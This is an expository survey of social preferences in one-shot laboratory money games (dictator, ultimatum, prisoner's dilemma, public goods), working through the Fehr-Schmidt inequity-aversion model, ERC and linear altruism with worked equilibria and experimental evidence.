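# Social preferences in one-shot money games: inequity aversion, reciprocity, moral norms and their use in AI agents

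## One-shot money games and how people play them

Social preferences are preferences that depend on other people's monetary payoffs as well as one's own. Someone who has them will give up money to help or hurt another person. Economists study them mainly through short laboratory games in which a few strangers each make one choice, the choices determine how much money everyone takes home, and nobody learns who the others were. The most profitable choice is usually easy to find, but many people instead give money to a stranger or refuse money so that another player gets none either.

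Since the 1970s, economists have tried to describe this behaviour with utility functions, formulas that score outcomes or actions so that players act as if they were picking the highest score. Some formulas account for a dislike of unequal payoffs. Others account for concern for other players' welfare, willingness to repay kindness and unkindness or, more recently, commitment to moral norms. Researchers now test language models in the same games, and the models of human behaviour are one possible guide for AI agents that bargain or share on someone's behalf.

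One-shot money games cover a small part of social life. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) acknowledge that many interactions are neither one-shot nor simultaneous and involve more than money. They limit their review to these games because a few of them isolate cooperation and altruism in a very bare form.

### Best replies and equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, the strategies each can choose without seeing the others' choices, and a rule for what each combination of strategies yields. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Two players each either cooperate or defect, and the running example here pays them as follows, with the row player's money first:

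| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the most, given the other player's strategy. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best reply in both cases. A dominant strategy gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. Defection is dominant for both players, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It pays each player 1, although mutual cooperation would pay each 3.

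### The experimenter sets the money, not the utilities

This reasoning treats the numbers in the table as a measure of what the players want. In an experiment, the numbers are sums of money, and the experimenter cannot control how much a participant values any combination of them. So Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, point out that laboratory "games" are not games in the theorist's sense, because a full game includes the players' preferences, which are unknown. Capraro and colleagues say that calling them games is a slight abuse of terminology.

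The difference can change the equilibria. Suppose both players in the running example would feel so bad about taking 5 while the other player gets 0 that this outcome is worth only 2 to them, and they value every other outcome at the money it brings. The best reply to cooperation is now to cooperate, which is worth 3 rather than 2, but the best reply to defection is still to defect. Defection is therefore no longer dominant, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. What a player should do depends on what they expect the other to do. An observer who sees someone defect cannot tell whether that person wanted to get 5 or was trying to avoid getting 0.

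The money-maximising prediction for a game assumes that players care only about their own money and know how to get the most of it. Behaviour that departs from the prediction suggests that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Most of the literature drops the assumption about motives and keeps the one about understanding. Critics have attacked this choice.

### The rules of four games

In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) receives a sum of money, say 10, and chooses how much of it to pass to a recipient who starts with nothing. A money-maximising dictator keeps all 10. The recipient has no say, so the dictator doesn't need to predict what the recipient will do.

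In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. In the original, sequential version, the responder sees the offer and then accepts or rejects it. In the simultaneous version, the responder names a minimum acceptable offer without seeing the proposer's offer. If the responder rejects the offer, or if it falls below the minimum, both get nothing. Otherwise they divide the money as proposed. If both players want only money, the standard prediction is that the responder accepts any positive amount and the proposer offers the smallest one available. In the simultaneous version, Nash equilibrium also allows other outcomes. For example, an offer of 5 out of 10 and a minimum of 5 form an equilibrium, because the proposer would lose everything by offering less and the responder would gain nothing by asking for less. The same is true whenever the offer equals the minimum.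 The standard prediction follows once we rule out minimums that can only hurt the responder. A minimum of 5, for instance, never earns more than a minimum of 1, and it earns less when the offer is between 1 and 4.

The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: T (temptation) for a lone defector, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for a lone cooperator, with T > R > P > S. This ordering alone makes defection dominant for a money maximiser. Many experimenters add the condition 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the pair the largest total. The running example meets this condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

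The linear public-goods game extends the dilemma to groups and to degrees of cooperation. Each of n players has an endowment e and contributes some part c of it, from nothing to everything, to a common pool. Every contributed unit pays m to each member of the group, the contributor included, so a player earns

e − c + m × (sum of all contributions),

where m lies between 1/n and 1. Because m is below 1, a contributor loses 1 − m on every unit, and a money maximiser contributes nothing. Because m is above 1/n, the group as a whole gains. With four players, an endowment of 100 and m = 0.4, everybody ends with 100 if nobody contributes and with 160 if everybody contributes everything. A lone full contributor is left with 40 while the other three get 140 each.

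### Why the experiments are one-shot and anonymous

Outside the laboratory, people who help a neighbour or colleague may expect a favour in return or want to protect their reputation. Fehr and Charness give this as the reason for studying anonymous strangers who meet only once, since later benefits and reputation cannot explain what they do. Repetition would bring such motives back, because a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate early in a long series of prisoner's dilemmas if that keeps the partner cooperating.

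Fehr and Charness acknowledge that the design may leave out important parts of social relations. It is also harder to carry out than it sounds, because experimenters often have each participant play several "one-shot" games in a row to collect enough data. Participants who learn how the early games turned out carry that experience into the later ones. A common remedy is to withhold all results until the end and pay for one game drawn at random.

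### What people do

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred published experiments and found that dictators gave away an average of 28.3 percent of the sum. Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascon-Ramirez (2018) compare their own results with this figure in *Gender differences in altruism on Mechanical Turk*. Fehr and Charness give a lower typical average of around 20 percent. Differences in procedure may explain part of this variation. Grech et al. sorted the experiments in Engel's data by whether half the participants were dictators, everybody both gave and received, or everybody decided but only half the decisions led to payment. How much dictators give appears to depend on the protocol.

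The average also describes few actual people, because gifts cluster at nothing and exactly half. In one of the experiments by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 43.5 percent of dictators gave nothing, 43.1 percent gave half, and only about one in seven gave any other amount. A theory that explained only a mean gift of about a quarter would miss most of this pattern.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 ultimatum game results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Rejections are that rare because most proposers avoid the offers that provoke them. Most responders refuse offers of 20 percent or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*. Average offers differ considerably between studies. One group of 21 participants in Peru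 offered 26 percent and one of 11 in Japan offered 51 percent, but these samples are too small to show much about either country. In the simultaneous version of the game, where responders state the minimum they will accept in advance, Oosterbeek and colleagues found higher offers and less willingness to accept.

A responder who rejects an offer gives up money, which is hard to reconcile with money maximisation. A generous offer can be consistent with it, because a selfish proposer may fear rejection. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, people give less but still far more than nothing, which suggests that both fear of rejection and generosity motivate proposers. Capraro and colleagues also cite evidence that proposers typically offer more than the minimum they believe the responder would accept.

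Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is common and varies with the amounts. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 62 students play 15 versions with neutrally labelled options and no feedback between games. Between 37 and 77 percent cooperated, depending on the version. In a further online study with eight versions, cooperation ranged from 28 to 49 percent among students and from 40 to 60 percent among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. One of the eight versions paid 800, 500, 200 and 20 points for T, R, P and S, which is close to the proportions of the running example. In that version, 38 percent of the students and 40 percent of the workers cooperated.

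Defection is the dominant choice for a money maximiser in all these versions, so both the level of cooperation and its variation need explaining. Gächter and colleagues compared three quantities: the gains from cooperating, measured as the share of the reward that mutual defection destroys, (R − P)/R; temptation, the relative gain from exploiting a cooperator, (T − R)/T; and risk, the relative loss from being exploited, (P − S)/P. Cooperation rose with the gains from cooperating in both studies and fell clearly with temptation in the online one. Risk had no detectable effect. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, had analysed 96 earlier studies and found that risk was the best predictor of cooperation in one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues re-analysed those data using only the 36 games in which mutual cooperation maximises the total payoff, the estimated effect of risk shrank from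 −0.255 to −0.045 and was no longer statistically significant. Their own experiments are the better guide for games like the running example because they vary one quantity at a time within a fixed procedure.

In public-goods games, by contrast, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) found that doubling m from 0.4 to 0.8 hardly changed contributions. People in groups of four made a single contribution decision and gave, on average, 40 to 50 percent of their endowment. With the endowment unchanged, contributions fell by 0.7 percentage points when m doubled (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). For each unit contributed, a person gives up 0.6 to bring the other three a total of 1.2 at m = 0.4, and gives up 0.2 to bring them 2.4 at m = 0.8, so the benefit to others per unit of personal cost rises from 2 to 12. The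 flat response differs from repeated-play experiments, which have long found that contributions rise with m, and is hard to reconcile with any utility function in which people weigh their own cost against what others gain.

Larger sums weaken these patterns but don't remove them. In the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, the sums to be divided run up to 17.6 percent of a country's yearly GDP per person, and going from the smallest to the largest lowers the offered share by less than six percentage points. Responders reject less often when more is at stake. Fehr and Charness report that many kinds of other-regarding behaviour persist at stakes of up to $10,000. For the dictator game, *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes* (Raihani, Mace and Lamba, 2013) found a very small effect among American participants, while Indian participants gave a smaller share at $10. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*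 (Novakova and Flegr, 2013) used a questionnaire to ask 524 biology students about hypothetical sums from roughly $1 to $10,000, and their answers shifted with the amount in both the dictator and the ultimatum game.

### Are the givers confused?

Misunderstanding the instructions or payoffs is unlikely to explain why people give money away in the dictator game. Brañas-Garza and colleagues assembled 3,583 dictators from experiments on Mechanical Turk, all of whom had correctly answered which choice would earn the dictator the most and which would earn the recipient the most. These dictators gave 30.8 percent on average, slightly more than the average in Engel's data, when they should have given less if misunderstanding produced the gifts. The sums were only 10 or 20 cents, which makes generosity cheap, but stakes had only a weak effect among Americans in the study by Raihani and colleagues,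 which suggests that the small sums account for little of the giving.

There is also fairly good evidence that people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even when they understand the payoffs. In the online study by Gächter and colleagues, participants had to answer eight questions about each game's payoffs correctly before they could choose, and many still cooperated.

The objection is strongest for the public-goods game. A standard test has people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants showed confusion about the payoffs in this setting, and that contributions fell most when people could see their own earnings and learn from them. More than half said they were trying to make as much money as possible. On this reading, most apparent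 altruism in the game comes from selfish people who have not yet learned how to play.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made participants pass a quiz before playing in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, and by their measure only 2.5 to 4 percent then misunderstood the game. They concluded that social preferences drive contributions to other humans, and suggested that people who contribute to computers may be following a social norm. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that many participants were still confused after the quiz. When asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute, 74 percent of the participants in one of those studies answered incorrectly. The correct answer is no. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected in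 *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions.

*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports a more direct experiment, in which some participants were told which strategies maximise individual and group income and others had to work this out themselves. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is evidence against the idea that people contribute only because nobody has told them how to earn the most, although people who have been told may still believe that their own contribution will lead others to contribute. Contributions to a public good are therefore a less reliable measure of concern for others than dictator gifts, and researchers still dispute how much of these contributions is due to error.

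Participants who fully understand the payoffs may still see the situation differently. *Thoughts about the dictator and trust game* asked people how they perceived these games. Their perceptions of the same game varied widely, changed with the order of play, and correlated with their behavior.

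## Inequity aversion and the games it creates

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up money to make payoffs more equal. A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 does this, and so does a dictator who gives away 5. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, describe it as a conditional form of altruism or envy. An inequity-averse person likes to see someone else get more money if this narrows the gap between them and dislikes it if this widens the gap. An altruist likes it in both cases, and a spiteful person likes it in neither.

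### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

The best-known formula dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people share money in the ultimatum game but accept very unequal outcomes in competitive markets. For two players, where player i receives x_i and player j receives x_j, the utility of player i is

U_i = x_i − α_i × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i × max(x_i − x_j, 0).

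The first term is the player's own money. The second is the loss from being behind, often called envy, and alpha (α) is the loss per unit of disadvantage. The third is the loss from being ahead, often called guilt, and beta (β) is the loss per unit of advantage. Only one of the two losses can apply at a time. For a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6, an outcome where both players get 3 is worth 3. Getting 5 while the other gets 0 is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, and getting 0 while the other gets 5 is worth 0 − 1 × 5 = −5. If α and β are both zero, the player cares only about their own money.

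With n players, the formula compares player i with everyone else in turn and averages the gaps:

U_i = x_i − α_i/(n − 1) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i/(n − 1) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0),

where the sums run over all the other players. Dividing by n − 1 keeps inequality from mattering more simply because the group is larger. The comparison is self-centred, since the player doesn't care about gaps between two other people. Capraro and colleagues call utility functions like this one outcome-based, because they depend only on who gets how much money.

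The formula treats equal payoffs as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt defend this for the laboratory, where participants arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles at random. Whom people compare themselves with outside the laboratory is, in their view, an empirical question.

Fehr and Schmidt also assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. The first assumption rests on a study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank divisions of money between themselves and another person. People strongly disliked getting less than the other person. Many also disliked getting more, though less strongly. Fehr and Schmidt see this as a form of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

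The upper limit on β excludes people who would burn money just to be less far ahead. A person who is ahead and throws away 1 narrows the gap by 1, so someone with β = 1 would be willing to do it. Giving 1 to the other person narrows the gap by 2, so someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping the money and giving it away. The lower limit excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but argue that they hardly affect the equilibria of the games in question.

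α has no upper limit. A player who is behind will give up 1 if the other player loses at least (1 + α)/α as a result. With α = 4, the player will give up 1 to make the other lose 1.25.

### Dividing a sum of money

Suppose a proposer offers s out of 10 and s is below 5. Accepting leaves the responder 10 − 2s behind, so the offer is worth s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting gives both players nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts only if

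s ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α).

This threshold is 2.5 for α = 0.5, 3.33 for α = 1 and 4.44 for α = 4. It approaches 5 as α grows but never reaches it. Even mild envy has a large effect, since a responder with α = 1/3 rejects anything below 2. A responder with β below 1 always accepts offers of 5 or more, because they would rather be ahead than leave both players with nothing. In the simultaneous version of the game, a responder who names this threshold as their minimum acceptable offer never does worse than if they had named another number.

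A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, while one with β below 0.5 wants to keep as much as possible and offers only what the responder will accept. If the proposer doesn't know the responder's α, even a completely selfish proposer may make a generous offer. Suppose half of all responders have α = 0.5 and half have α = 1. An offer of 2.5 out of 10 leaves the proposer 7.5 but is accepted only half the time, for an average of 3.75. An offer of 3.33 is always accepted and leaves 6.67. The model accounts for the main facts about the ultimatum game, including that offers above half are rare and that smaller offers are rejected more often.

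The model does less well in the dictator game. A dictator who gives s has a utility of (10 − s) − β(10 − 2s) for any gift up to half. Each unit given costs the dictator 1 and reduces the guilt-inducing advantage by 2, so giving raises utility only if β is above 0.5. Dictators above that threshold should give exactly 5, and those below it should give nothing. Only a dictator with β of exactly 0.5 would be willing to give an amount in between.

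This prediction fits the data of Brañas-Garza and colleagues, whose dictators mostly gave nothing or half. But Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 60 percent of dictators gave an amount in between, and they accept that such data refute the prediction. To fix this, they let guilt rise faster than the gap, so that a dictator gives until the remaining advantage no longer bothers them enough to give more. This makes the model more realistic but less simple, and people still use the linear version in most applications.

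### Why competing responders accept tiny offers

Even if people reject low offers because they dislike inequality, they may still accept them in markets. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere, a proposer made one offer to five responders at once. One of the responders who accepted, chosen at random, received the offer, and the others got nothing. If all five refused, nobody got anything. By the fifth and last round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 percent of the money.

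Inequity aversion can explain this without assuming that the responders had become selfish. Suppose a proposer offers 1 out of 10 to two responders, both with α = 1 and β = 0.6. In an ordinary ultimatum game, such a responder would value the offer at 1 − 8 = −7 and reject it. But if the other responder is going to accept, refusing no longer prevents inequality, because the proposer still gets 9 and the other responder gets 1. Refusing then gives a utility of 0 − 9/2 − 1/2 = −5. If both accept, each has an even chance of winning the draw for the 1. Winning is worth 1 − 8/2 − 0.6 × 1/2 = −3.3 and losing is worth −5, so accepting is better on average, at −4.15.

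Fehr and Schmidt prove that, for this reason, there is always an equilibrium in which every responder accepts every offer. The proposer then offers nothing, unless the proposer's own β is at least (n − 1)/n, where n counts all the players. There may be other equilibria in which the responders all refuse low offers. If everyone else refuses, a single responder can restore equality by refusing as well, and will do so when the offer is at most

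10α/((1 − β)(n − 1) + 2α + β).

For α = 1 and β = 0.6, this limit is 3.33 with one responder, 2.94 with two and 2.17 with five, and it keeps falling as the group grows. The lowest individual limit applies to the whole group, so one responder with α = 0 makes collective refusal impossible.

Competition among proposers has an even stronger effect. Roth and colleagues ran experiments in four countries in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, and after five or six rounds the responder was getting practically everything. In the model, two proposers are enough for this result, whatever their α and β. A proposer who loses earns less than the responder anyway, so it is better to offer a little more and win.

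Selfish-looking behaviour in a market is therefore weak evidence of selfish preferences. The effect of fairness on behaviour depends on whether one person acting alone can make the outcome more equal. Fehr and Schmidt expect fairness to matter more in labour markets because workers can put in less effort after accepting a low wage, whereas shoppers have no similar option. The evidence on competing responders is thin, however, because it comes from one small experiment in which offers were still falling at the end.

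### Contributing to a public good

In the linear public-goods game, a contributor loses 1 − m on each unit and everyone else gains m, so the contributor falls by 1 relative to every other player. If the contributor is ahead of everyone, this removes guilt worth β, and the unit changes the contributor's utility by m + β − 1. This is the most a unit can add, because if some of the others are already level or ahead, falling further behind them causes envy. A player for whom m + β is below 1 therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

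With m = 0.4, a player needs a β of at least 0.6 to consider contributing, while with m = 0.8 a β of 0.2 is enough. Doubling m should therefore turn some free riders into potential contributors. Struwe and colleagues found a flat response, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction unless almost nobody has a β between 0.2 and 0.6 or people expect the others to contribute little.

Even players with a high β stop contributing if there are too many free riders. Let k be the number of free riders, meaning players for whom m + β is below 1. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if k/(n − 1) exceeds m/2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. In a group of four with m = 0.4, a single free rider is enough to cause this. The other three could keep contributing only if the guilt of letting down the other two contributors outweighed the monetary cost and the envy of the free rider combined, which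 would require 2β ≥ 1.8 + α. That is impossible when α is at least β and β is below 1. If m + β is above 1 for everyone, any contribution level that all four share is an equilibrium.

Fehr and Schmidt tested this on the final round of repeated public-goods experiments, in which 73 percent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. They chose the final round because participants had had time to understand the game. People who decide only once contribute far more, as they did in the experiments of Struwe and colleagues. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model cannot explain how play changes over time, so it predicts where behaviour settles better than it predicts what people do in a game they have never played.

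The same model predicts a lot of cooperation if players can see what others contributed and then pay to reduce their earnings. A player with a high enough α will pay to punish a free rider because this narrows a gap the player dislikes. In a group of four with m = 0.4, where it costs 0.2 to take 1 away from another player, one player with α above 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 is enough to make full contributions an equilibrium. Strong envy, which makes cooperation harder without punishment, therefore makes it easier when players can punish. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, most participants contributed little or nothing in the final round without punishment, while about 80 percent of the same people contributed everything in the final round with it.

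### The prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game

Replacing the money in the running example with Fehr-Schmidt utilities changes only the two outcomes in which one player defects alone:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5α, 5 − 5β |
| **Row defects** | 5 − 5β, −5α | 1, 1 |

Each player values outcomes using their own α and β. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5β, so cooperation becomes a best reply once β reaches 0.4. Against a defector, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth −5α, which is never positive, so defection is the best reply for every α. If both players have a β of at least 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If only one player does, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because the other player defects whatever the first does.

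In any prisoner's dilemma, the model predicts that a player will cooperate with a cooperator if β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S). Raising R, the reward for mutual cooperation, makes this condition easier to meet. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini raised R from 3 to 6 in three steps while keeping T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, which lowered the required β from 0.67 to 0.17. Cooperation rose from 23 to 34, 51 and then 60 percent. The model predicts a rise, but altruism would also produce one.

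The order of moves also matters. A second player with β above 0.4 who can see the first player's move will copy it, which gives a selfish first player a reason to cooperate. In the running example, cooperating earns the first player more on average if the chance of meeting such a second player is above one-third, since 3 times that chance is then more than the 1 from mutual defection. Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously.

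### How confident a cooperator has to be

When the players move simultaneously, an inequity-averse player has to guess what the other will do. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3p − 5α(1 − p) on average and defecting is worth (5 − 5β)p + (1 − p). For a player with β above 0.4, cooperating is at least as good if

p ≥ (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1).

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the threshold is 6/7, or about 86 percent. It is so high because cooperating with a cooperator gains this player only 1 unit of utility (3 instead of 2), while cooperating with a defector loses 6 (−5 instead of 1). A larger α raises the threshold, and a larger β lowers it.

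If α is at least β and β is below 1, the required probability in this game is more than two-thirds. The same bound holds for the similar game that Gächter and colleagues tested, in which about 40 percent of participants cooperated. Participants with such preferences who correctly predicted this rate would all have defected, so a 40 percent cooperation rate cannot be an equilibrium of this model, whatever the mix of preferences. Those who cooperated must have been far too optimistic about the others, minded being behind less than the model assumes, or had some other motive.

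Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses this dependence on beliefs for players who do not know each other's preferences. The main results concern a simpler kind of player, an altruist whose utility is their own money plus a times the other player's money. Such a player cooperates if

a ≥ [(P − S) + qK]/[(T − P) − qK], where K = (T − R) − (P − S)

and q is the probability they assign to the partner cooperating. In the running example K is 1 and the condition becomes a ≥ (1 + q)/(4 − q). An altruist who is sure that the partner will defect needs an a of only 0.25, while one who is sure that the partner will cooperate needs 0.67. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 and gives the other player 4 more, whereas cooperating with a cooperator costs 2 and gives only 3 more. Expecting cooperation thus makes an altruist less willing to cooperate, which is the opposite of its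 effect on an inequity-averse player.

Hashidate proves that the sign of K determines how many equilibria are possible when both players follow the same rule and share correct beliefs about how altruism is distributed. If the temptation to exploit a cooperator is greater than the loss from being exploited, K is positive and there is exactly one such equilibrium. If K is negative, there can be several. For example, when T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, with altruism spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, everyone cooperates if they all expect cooperation, and nobody cooperates if they all expect defection. Two groups with the same preferences could therefore behave completely differently in the same game.

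An appendix extends the analysis to inequity aversion and again links multiple equilibria to a negative K, but they can also occur when K is positive. In the running example K is 1, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria when both players have α = 1 and β = 0.6. Universal defection is always an equilibrium because no inequity-averse player cooperates with someone who is certain to defect. The appendix's numerical example has equilibria with cooperation rates of 0, 39 and 86 percent, but it allows β as high as 3, well above the limit of 1.

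Hashidate also considers players who distrust their own estimate of the partner's altruism and shift it towards the worst case. In an example with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, a fully confident player sees a 64 percent chance that the partner is altruistic enough to pass a benchmark. Enough doubt lowers this below 50 percent, which Hashidate treats as the point where cooperation breaks down. Hashidate acknowledges that the benchmark is a shortcut that ignores how the partner responds. Under the exact rule above, though, an altruist in this example would be more willing to cooperate after becoming more pessimistic about the partner's cooperation. The argument is more convincing for inequity-averse players. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6 who thinks the partner is 90 percent likely to cooperate will also cooperate, but will defect if caution lowers that estimate to 80 percent.

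### Comparing oneself with the group

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, developed a rival model whose title stands for equity, reciprocity and competition. Their players care about their own money and about their relative standing, which the model measures as their share of the total payoff. For a given amount of money, a player is happiest with an equal share, 1/n. A simple formula of this kind is

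U_i = x_i − k × (x_i/total − 1/n)²,

where k is the strength of the concern for relative standing. If everyone gets nothing, each player's share counts as equal.

The two models often lead to similar behaviour in two-player games. With k = 20, a responder rejects offers below about 1.9 out of 10. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 20 × 0.25 = 0, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Defecting is still the best reply to defection, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are again both equilibria.

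With the squared term and k = 20, a dictator gives 2.5, an intermediate amount that the straight-line model rules out. But nobody with this utility function gives exactly half, because near an equal split a small advantage still brings in money and causes almost no discomfort. Fehr and Schmidt object that exactly half is a very common choice. They also argue that, because discomfort is so weak near equality, the rival model leaves universal free riding as the only equilibrium of a public-goods game in which people can contribute any amount.

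With three or more players, it also matters whether people compare themselves with each person or with the whole group. Suppose three players each start with 10 in a public-goods game with m = 0.5, and two contribute everything while the third contributes nothing. The contributors end up with 10 each and the free rider with 20. One contributor can now spend 1 to take 5 away from either of the others. The last column gives that contributor's Fehr-Schmidt utility for α = 1 and β = 0.6.

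| | Punisher | Other contributor | Free rider | Punisher's share | Fehr-Schmidt utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No punishment** | 10 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| **Punish the free rider** | 9 | 10 | 15 | 26.5% | 5.5 |
| **Punish the contributor** | 9 | 5 | 20 | 26.5% | 2.3 |

Either punishment leaves the punisher with 9 out of a total of 34, so a player who cares only about their own money and their share of the total has no reason to prefer one target to the other. A Fehr-Schmidt player punishes the free rider and would rather do nothing than punish the fellow contributor. Fehr and Gächter found that the vast majority of punishments were by contributors against free riders. This is evidence against the view that players compare themselves with the group average, but it doesn't establish that they punish because they dislike inequality, since they are also likely to resent the free rider's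 behaviour.

Neither model includes concern about inequality among other people. For example, someone who has 10 might choose whether two others get 2 and 6 or 4 each. In both models this person is indifferent, because the total and the average gap between their payoff and the others' are the same either way.

### Judging fairness before or after chance

All the formulas so far assign a utility to a definite set of payoffs. When payoffs depend on chance, there are two ways to apply a formula. One is to calculate the utility of every possible outcome and take the average, which measures fairness after the outcome is known. The other is to calculate each player's expected payoff and apply the formula to those amounts, which measures fairness beforehand.

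The difference can be large. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people gets 10, and one of them has α = 1 and β = 0.6. If this person judges inequality by the final payoffs, winning is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and losing is worth −10, for an average of −3, so they would rather both players get nothing than toss the coin. If they judge it by expected payoffs, each player expects 5, the gap is zero and the toss is worth 5.

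Fehr and Schmidt judge fairness afterwards in their analysis of competing responders, and Hashidate does the same for the prisoner's dilemma. The timing makes little difference for the responders. In the example with two responders and an offer of 1, accepting when the other responder accepts is worth −4.15 if fairness is judged afterwards and −3.75 if it is judged beforehand. Both are better than the −5 from refusing.

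When players judge fairness matters a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma, because they may use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the partner in the running example cooperates with probability p and the player with probability r, the player is 5 ahead with probability (1 − r)p and 5 behind with probability r(1 − p). The expected gap is therefore 5(p − r), which is zero when both cooperate equally often. The player's expected money is 1 + 4p − r(1 + p), so each unit increase in r costs at most 2 and reduces the expected advantage by 5. A player with β above 0.4 who judges fairness beforehand will therefore raise r until it equals p, but no further, because a higher r would put the player behind in expectation.

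If both players are like this, any shared probability of cooperating, from 0 to 1, is an equilibrium. Two players with α = 1 and β = 0.6 who judge fairness afterwards have only three equilibria, in which both cooperate with probability 0, 6/7 or 1. Either of them would defect against a partner who cooperates half the time.

Judging fairness beforehand raises two problems. The first is that a player who plans to cooperate half the time might toss a coin, see it come up "cooperate", and then recalculate. If the player now judges fairness only from after the toss, cooperating is worth −1 and defecting 1.5, so the player will want to defect anyway. The plan holds only if the player still counts the toss as part of what made the outcome fair. The second problem is deciding how far back to go. In most dictator experiments, chance decides who becomes the dictator, so a dictator who judged fairness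 before that draw could justify keeping all 10 by saying that both players had the same chance of getting it.

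## Altruism, total payoff and earned shares

Unlike inequality-averse people, the altruists in Hashidate's analysis value others' money in the same way whoever is ahead. These linear altruists have the utility

U_i = x_i + a × x_j,

where a is a fixed weight on the other player's money. In larger groups the weight applies to the sum of the others' payoffs. A selfish player has a = 0, and a spiteful player has a negative a.

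### Why one weight is not enough

A linear altruist who gives away 1 in a dictator game loses 1 and gains a from the recipient's payoff, so they give nothing if a is below 1 and everything if a is above 1. Giving exactly half, which is common, fits this model only if a = 1, and in that case every other division is equally good.

Rejected offers are a bigger problem for the altruism model. Accepting s out of 10 is worth s + a(10 − s) and rejecting is worth 0, so a responder rejects only if a is below −s/(10 − s). Rejecting 2 out of 10 requires a below −0.25, but someone with a negative a would give nothing in the dictator game. A population of altruists and spiteful people could produce both giving and rejections, but Fehr and Charness point out that the same people raise another person's payoff in some situations and lower it in others, which neither altruism nor spite can explain.

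A single weight on the other person's payoff doesn't fit even all the choices in which people help. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) let students give up 100 so that another person would gain 400. In Berkeley, 73 percent did so when they would otherwise have 700 and the other person 200, so that helping gave each of them 600. In Barcelona, only 33 percent did so when they would otherwise have 600 and the other person 300, so that helping left them with 500 and the other person with 700. A linear altruist would make the same decision in both cases, helping if the weight, a, is above 0.25. The students were in different cities, which may explain part of the difference.

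A statistical fit to 903 choices in all their two-player games leads to the same conclusion. The best single weight corresponds to an a of about 0.27 and fits the choices better than pure selfishness. Letting the weight depend on who is ahead improves the fit much more, and a is then about 0.74 for a person who is ahead and close to zero for one who is behind.

### Putting a price on giving

Before choosing a formula, one can ask whether people's gifts follow any stable preference. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students play dictator games in which the price of giving varied. A student might have 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept or 2 points if given away, so that giving the other person a point cost half a point. Across the games, this price ranged from one-quarter to 4. Each student made 8 or 11 such choices, and the experimenters carried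 out one chosen at random, paying 10 cents a point.

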